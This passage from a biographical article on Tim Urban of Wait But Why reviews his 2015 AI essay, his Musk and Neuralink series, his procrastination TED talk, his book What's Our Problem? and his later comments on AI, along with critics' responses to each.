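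The essay's main argument still holds up: machines may become more intelligent than us, that intelligence would not by itself give them our values, and the problem deserves work in advance. Its timetable and its picture of a near-consensus hold up less well. Urban was closer than his critic Muehlhauser on at least one detail. Muehlhauser thought artificial neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells, were probably a poor example of the brain-inspired ideas that AGI would need, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks.

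Urban did print one expert's objection. A digression in Part 2 describes "gray goo", microscopic robots that use living matter to copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. Urban calculated that this would take 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours. Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the term, emailed him to say that the scenario belonged with the zombies, and Urban added the email to the post.

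### Elon Musk and Neuralink

Urban had quoted Musk in Part 2 as one of the people worried about AI. Musk read the essay and got in touch, which led to a four-part series published between May and November 2015. It was based on about ten hours of interviews and ran to about 90,000 words. The first part is a profile called *Elon Musk: The World's Raddest Man*. The second covers the history of energy and cars and explains Tesla's plans, and the third covers the history of spaceflight and explains SpaceX's plan for a colony on Mars. The last, *The Cook and the Chef*, is about how Musk thinks. Urban argued that Musk succeeded by being a chef, who works out what the ingredients can do, rather than a cook, who follows recipes.

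Urban returned to AI in April 2017 with *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a post about a company Musk had helped found to connect brains to computers. Musk and members of the team explained their plans to Urban. His post starts with how neurons work and builds up to the device, which he called a "wizard hat" for the brain. The company planned to start with implants for people with brain injuries and disease, but its long-term purpose was to help humanity cope with AI.

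Musk argued, roughly, that nobody was going to stop the development of AI, and that one company or government with a superintelligent machine would have terrifying power. He thought it would be safer for many people to have that power. In his view, people already use phones and computers as an extra layer of their minds, but communicate with them slowly, by typing or talking. He believed a fast enough link would make AI feel like part of its user, and that the AI would then carry out human wishes because it belonged to a human mind.

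In "The AI Revolution", Urban had reported a similar reassurance from Kurzweil, that advanced AI would share our values because it would be us, and said that the people on Anxious Avenue did not accept it. Musk took the danger far more seriously than Kurzweil did, but Urban's staircase points to a problem with his solution. A fast link speeds up communication, but the essay had used chimps to argue that speed does not make up for a difference in quality. Connecting a chimp's brain to an engineer's would not make the chimp an equal partner. The implants would also have to arrive before ASI did. Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might be able to use such a device in eight to ten years. Neuralink's first human patient, in January 2024, was a paralyzed man who used his implant to move a cursor.

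Critics have found Urban too favorable to Musk, and the title of the first profile supports them. Musk reportedly had no editorial control over the series, but he had chosen a writer who already admired him, and he and his staff were the main source for what his companies would do next. Urban later recommended the SpaceX article to readers of his AI essay as "a post I got to work on with Elon Musk". Urban had sought out skeptics for the cryonics post, but in the Musk posts he mostly explained the plans as Musk and his staff saw them. The posts are therefore a good guide to what Musk hoped to do, but a weaker guide to whether it would work.

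## The TED talk, the book and later statements on AI, 2016 to 2026

In February 2016, a few months after finishing his series on Musk, Urban gave a talk about procrastination at TED, a conference that posts videos of short talks online for free. That June he began a short post about what was going wrong in American society, which grew into a book he published in 2023. In both the talk and the book, he describes people in whom a more impulsive part of the mind overrides reasoning. After his 2017 post on Neuralink, he discussed AI mostly in interviews.

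### The TED talk on procrastination

Urban adapted his TED talk, *Inside the mind of a master procrastinator*, from his blog posts about procrastination. According to a transcript on Coconote, a note-taking site, he told the audience that TED had invited him about six months earlier. Sinow reports that he threw the talk together three days before he had to give it, the same amount of time he had left himself to write his senior thesis.

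Urban's model of the mind has three characters. The rational decision-maker plans ahead. In a procrastinator, he shares control with the instant gratification monkey, which lives in the present and wants only what is easy and fun. The monkey usually wins, and the procrastinator ends up in what Urban calls the Dark Playground, where guilt spoils the leisure. The monkey fears only the panic monster, which sleeps until a deadline is close or there is a risk of public embarrassment. When the monster wakes, the monkey runs away and the procrastinator gets the work done.

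The serious point of the talk is that this system can produce a ninety-page thesis but fails when there is no deadline. The original post, *Why Procrastinators Procrastinate*, which survives in a copy at Duke University, lists getting in shape, learning the guitar, changing careers and writing a book among the things that never happen because the panic monster takes no interest in them. Urban's composing career had gone much the same way. He ended the talk with a chart of a ninety-year life, with one box for each week, to show how few boxes there are.

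Urban based the model on his own habits, not on psychological research. It explains why a person can meet every deadline at work and still be stuck, but not why some people procrastinate far more than others.

According to the World Science Festival, the talk was the most watched of its year and the first TED video to reach 10 million views in its first year. Several older talks had already reached 10 million, so Sinow is wrong to call it the first to do so. 24/7 Wall St.'s *25 Most Viewed TED Talks of All Time* (2022) ranked it third in January 2022. A later speaker biography from the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, also ranks it third, with 68 million views. By 2025 it had about 75 million and had moved up to second.

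### From a "mini-post" to a book

Urban told the story of the book in Wait But Why's *A Short History of My Last Six Years*. On June 18, 2016, he was looking through his list of post ideas, many of them about future technology, when he noticed that he no longer felt his usual optimism about it. Tribalism and public shaming seemed to be getting worse. He decided to write a "mini-post", which he would normally type straight into the blog's software, but he did not know where to begin. He was also afraid of a subject for the first time, and he suspected the fear was an important part of the subject.

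For the next three years he believed he was nearly done. He wanted to tell the whole story, so whenever he read something relevant he changed the outline to include it. Researching until he ran out of questions had worked for cryonics, but he could not run out of questions about American society, and by then he had no publication day to meet. The project folder eventually held 11,081 documents.

In mid-2019 he split the material into a series, hoping that the thought of waiting readers would make him finish. In *The Story of Us*, Urban (2019) treated society as a giant organism made of many people thinking together that could easily deteriorate. He published the first chapter in August. He had written more than 100,000 words by December, when The Sunday Long Read interviewed him for *Three Years Later, WaitButWhy writer Tim Urban Is Still Responding* (2019).

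He had planned twelve chapters. The first ten set out his general ideas, and the eleventh was to apply them to recent news. The draft of the eleventh soon became longer than the first ten combined. By the middle of 2020, with the pandemic under way and protesters marching past his apartment, passages he had written a few months earlier already seemed stale. He started again in a blank document, this time writing a book.

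He finished a first version in December 2021. It had 250,000 words according to the blog, or 200,000 according to what he told Sinow, compared with 121,000 in the published book. Cutting went slowly because he kept rewriting sections instead of shortening them. In June 2022, he got a deadline he could not move, for personal reasons, and recognized the panic monster as "an old friend". He finished three more versions by December. *What's Our Problem? A Self-Help Book for Societies* came out on February 21, 2023, with 303 drawings. A condensed and rewritten version of the series makes up a quarter of the book.

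*The Story of Us*, which some catalogs list as a separate book, almost certainly never came out. Read This Twice dates it 2019, and other lists give 2022 and a different ISBN. But Urban had only an overlong draft at the end of 2021, and in December 2022 Sinow described the book due in February as Urban's first and said an Amazon page seemed to call it *The Story of Us*. The listings are probably left over from an earlier plan for the same book.

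*What's Our Problem?* first came out only as an ebook, an audiobook and a web version, because printing a long book in full color would have delayed it by many months. The bookseller The Nile lists a 496-page paperback dated November 2024. Urban had told Sinow that he never wanted to write "a grand dissertation of the world" again, though he agreed that people who say this often go on to write another. His next book is about the history of the universe, according to Metacast's *How to Take Back Your Own Mind (ft. Tim Urban)* (2025), a transcript of his interview with the self-help writer Mark Manson.

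### The argument of *What's Our Problem?*

The book again divides the mind, this time into two parts. The Primitive Mind runs on instincts that suited life in small tribes. The Higher Mind can reflect on itself and can see that it now lives in an advanced civilization. Boris Smus, a reader who published notes on the series, matched the pair to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Urban treats them as the two ends of a spectrum, and this gives him the Thinking Ladder, which has four rungs:

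- A person thinking like a scientist, on the top rung, starts from "I don't know" and goes where the evidence leads.
- One thinking like a sports fan hopes for a particular answer but still wants a fair game.
- One thinking like an attorney starts from the conclusion and collects evidence for it.
- One thinking like a zealot is certain, and takes any challenge to the belief as an attack.

Groups can also be high or low on the Ladder. In an "Idea Lab", people test one another's ideas and become smarter together. In an "Echo Chamber", they repeat what the group already believes, and the group becomes what Urban calls a golem, which is big, strong and stupid.

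Urban applies the Ladder to politics by adding a vertical axis to the usual left-right line. The horizontal position shows what people think, and the vertical position shows how they came to think it. He therefore objects when people call him a centrist. He told Manson that a centrist thinks the parties are about equally right on each issue, whereas he thinks the right may be far more correct on some issues and the left on others. He told Sinow that he wanted radical left-wing voices in the debate, as long as they did not make others afraid to disagree. As one test, he suggests asking how you would react if the other side had done the same thing.

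Urban thinks the United States has been slipping down the Ladder. Part of his explanation, which he repeated to Manson, is that there was about as much tribalism in the 1950s as there is now, but it was spread over three levels. Some Americans directed theirs at the Soviet Union, some at the other party, and some at rival factions within their own party. Then the foreign threat faded, and nearly all progressives ended up in one party and nearly all conservatives in the other. The hostility became concentrated between Democrats and Republicans, and the media inflamed it.

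The rest of the book consists of two American case studies, one of which is a chapter on the Republican Party. *Why Centrism Is Morally Indefensible* (2023), a hostile review by Nathan J. Robinson in Current Affairs, quotes Urban as saying that he used to think the right was the problem, but had come to think the country had too little high-rung conservatism. His example is Ronald Reagan, who in Urban's view held firm principles, compromised on policy and spoke to Americans as one community.

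The other case study takes three chapters and covers a movement Urban calls social justice fundamentalism, rather than the Democratic Party. He distinguishes the movement from open-minded progressivism and accuses it of policing how people speak, teach and hire, and of severely punishing small offenses. He compares it to a Trojan horse that enters institutions under words like "diversity" and "inclusion". His examples include the 2017 protests against the political scientist Charles Murray at Middlebury College and Google's firing of James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo about differences between men and women.

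In the book's introduction, Wait But Why's *The Big Picture*, Urban explains why this subject belongs on a blog about AI and space. He imagines human history as a book of about 1,000 pages, each covering 250 years, which puts us at the start of page 1,001. Technology advances faster with every page, and it multiplies both good and bad. Page 1,000 brought long lives and political freedom, but also two world wars, nuclear weapons and climate change. Page 1,001 could bring an end to disease and poverty, but its dangers include advanced AI and bioweapons.

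Wisdom does not accumulate the way technology does, because societies forget what they learned from earlier disasters, while engineers will not forget the integrated circuit and go back to vacuum tubes. Urban pictures societies as giants who grow clumsier as they climb a narrowing mountain ridge. In the book people may stumble by themselves, whereas in "The AI Revolution" a superintelligent machine would knock humanity off a balance beam.

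### Praise and criticism

Musk endorsed the book on Twitter, but this is weak evidence of its quality because he and Urban had already worked together. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger wrote a more useful favorable review, *What's Our Problem by Tim Urban (Book Review)*. He praised Urban for going to original sources and considered the distinction between horizontal and vertical politics Urban's most important contribution.

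Some disappointed reviewers of the book had liked the blog. One, who had supported it on Patreon for years, complained in *What's Our Problem? by Tim Urban* (2023) that Urban did not live up to the ideals he set out in the first part. *What's Not Our Problem* (2023) traced most of his ideas to four similar writers, including the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, and said that the four cover "a tiny corner" of political thought. His AI essay had a similar weakness, since it relied mostly on Kurzweil and Bostrom, but the weakness matters more in a book that recommends testing ideas against very different ones.

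Robinson objects mainly to Urban's choice of subject. He finds it shocking that anyone could spend six years asking what is wrong with society and answer that politics is too tribal. He says Urban wrote the book without considering nuclear proliferation, the climate crisis, global inequality, medical bankruptcy or mass incarceration.

This is partly wrong. In the introduction, Urban names climate change, nuclear weapons and poverty and explains why he did not write about them. He argues that if people are losing the ability to think together, every other topic is secondary, because they will not solve any of their problems without it. But no chapter is about any of the problems on Robinson's list, and Urban's argument works only if bad public discussion is a major reason they persist. Robinson, a socialist, thinks they persist partly because moderates care more about civility than about ending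 injustice. His best example is Reagan. Urban commends Reagan for his inclusive speeches, but Robinson points out that Reagan's government armed death squads. Urban's scale measures how people argue, so it can give a high score to someone who does great harm.

Urban's argument supports writing about public reasoning, but it does not justify giving activists three times as many chapters as a party that had recently held the presidency and both houses of Congress. He told Sinow that he divided the book this way because the pressure to conform had become much better at shutting down discussion than it was ten years earlier. A movement that could do that would deserve a lot of attention. But a collection of incidents cannot show how common the fear is, and Robinson, who also dislikes seeing people lose their jobs for what they say, thinks Urban greatly exaggerates it.

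By January 2025 Urban thought the worst of the "wokeness" of 2020 was over. He told Manson that it was a craze comparable to the Red Scare of the 1950s, and that companies were quietly reversing the policies it had produced. He still worried that what he saw as its underlying cause, social media, remained in place. He also worried that the next craze might be white supremacy, a danger he had for years said people exaggerated.

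### Statements on AI, 2018 to 2026

Urban used an earlier version of the page-1,001 image in an interview with Y Combinator, published in January 2018. He described 100,000 years of history as a 500-page book and said humanity was about to turn to page 501, which would either begin an era without suffering or death or be the last page. He called technology a "monster god" running toward us and said it would turn out kind or cruel depending on what people did now. He was especially worried that the people building it wanted glory and success, like all primates, and that nobody was guiding its development as a whole.

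Urban did not expect to make developers less selfish, so he wanted to make AI safety the most admired work there was. He said people want whatever their culture admires. Someone who made a breakthrough in AI safety should win a Nobel Prize and appear on magazine covers, and people should view advances in building AI with some suspicion. He thought this would happen once enough people understood the danger and were afraid.

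Prestige would probably attract talented people. But the public might have trouble knowing whom to celebrate, because it is easier to see that a machine can do something new than to see that it is safe.

In February 2020 Urban told the journalist Ezra Klein, on Klein's Vox podcast, that humanity was living in the climax of a movie. He sounded calmer when he spoke to Sinow in April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected AI to have many unforeseen consequences, some frightening, but his gut feeling was that people would be happier in 2060. He looked forward to having sensors in his body and an AI that monitored them constantly, had access to his genome and told him what to eat and when to exercise. He said that by 2060 AI would always catch cancer early.

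In the 2015 essay, 2060 was also Urban's date for ASI, which he expected to either cure aging or end the human species. Better cancer screening would hardly matter in either case. He may have become less sure of the date, or he may just have been answering a question about everyday life.

In a January 2025 conversation with Manson, Urban compared ChatGPT to the early internet, or to Twitter before it had a retweet button. He said companies had not yet worked out how to make it addictive, but he expected them to. He predicted that a few people would get very rich and everyone else would adapt, and that society would notice the harm only afterwards and develop what he and Manson called antibodies, as it had with cigarettes. That process might take twenty years, which would be bearable if it happened once a century. Urban feared that AI would keep improving so quickly that the next change would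 arrive before society had adjusted to the last one.

Manson wondered whether AI might settle factual disputes and leave people to fight only over moral principles. Urban granted that this could lead to more violence, but he mostly liked the idea. He said that politics is for arguing about principles, and that people who have the facts wrong end up voting for things they do not really want. The idea is hard to reconcile with his prediction about addiction, because a company that wants people to keep coming back to its chatbot has a reason to let it flatter their opinions, as Urban complained cable news does.

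Urban returned to the topic of superintelligence in February 2026. VAST Data's *Main Stage — Wednesday Morning Program* lists him as a speaker on "The AI Revolution and the Road to Superintelligence", drawing on the research for his 2015 essay. The company sells data systems for AI, and the event was its first conference, held in Salt Lake City, according to NYSE's *Vast Forward 2026* (2026). The organizer describes the talk as a look at how AI may reshape humanity but gives no forecast or view on the danger, so the January 2025 interview is still a better guide to what Urban thinks.
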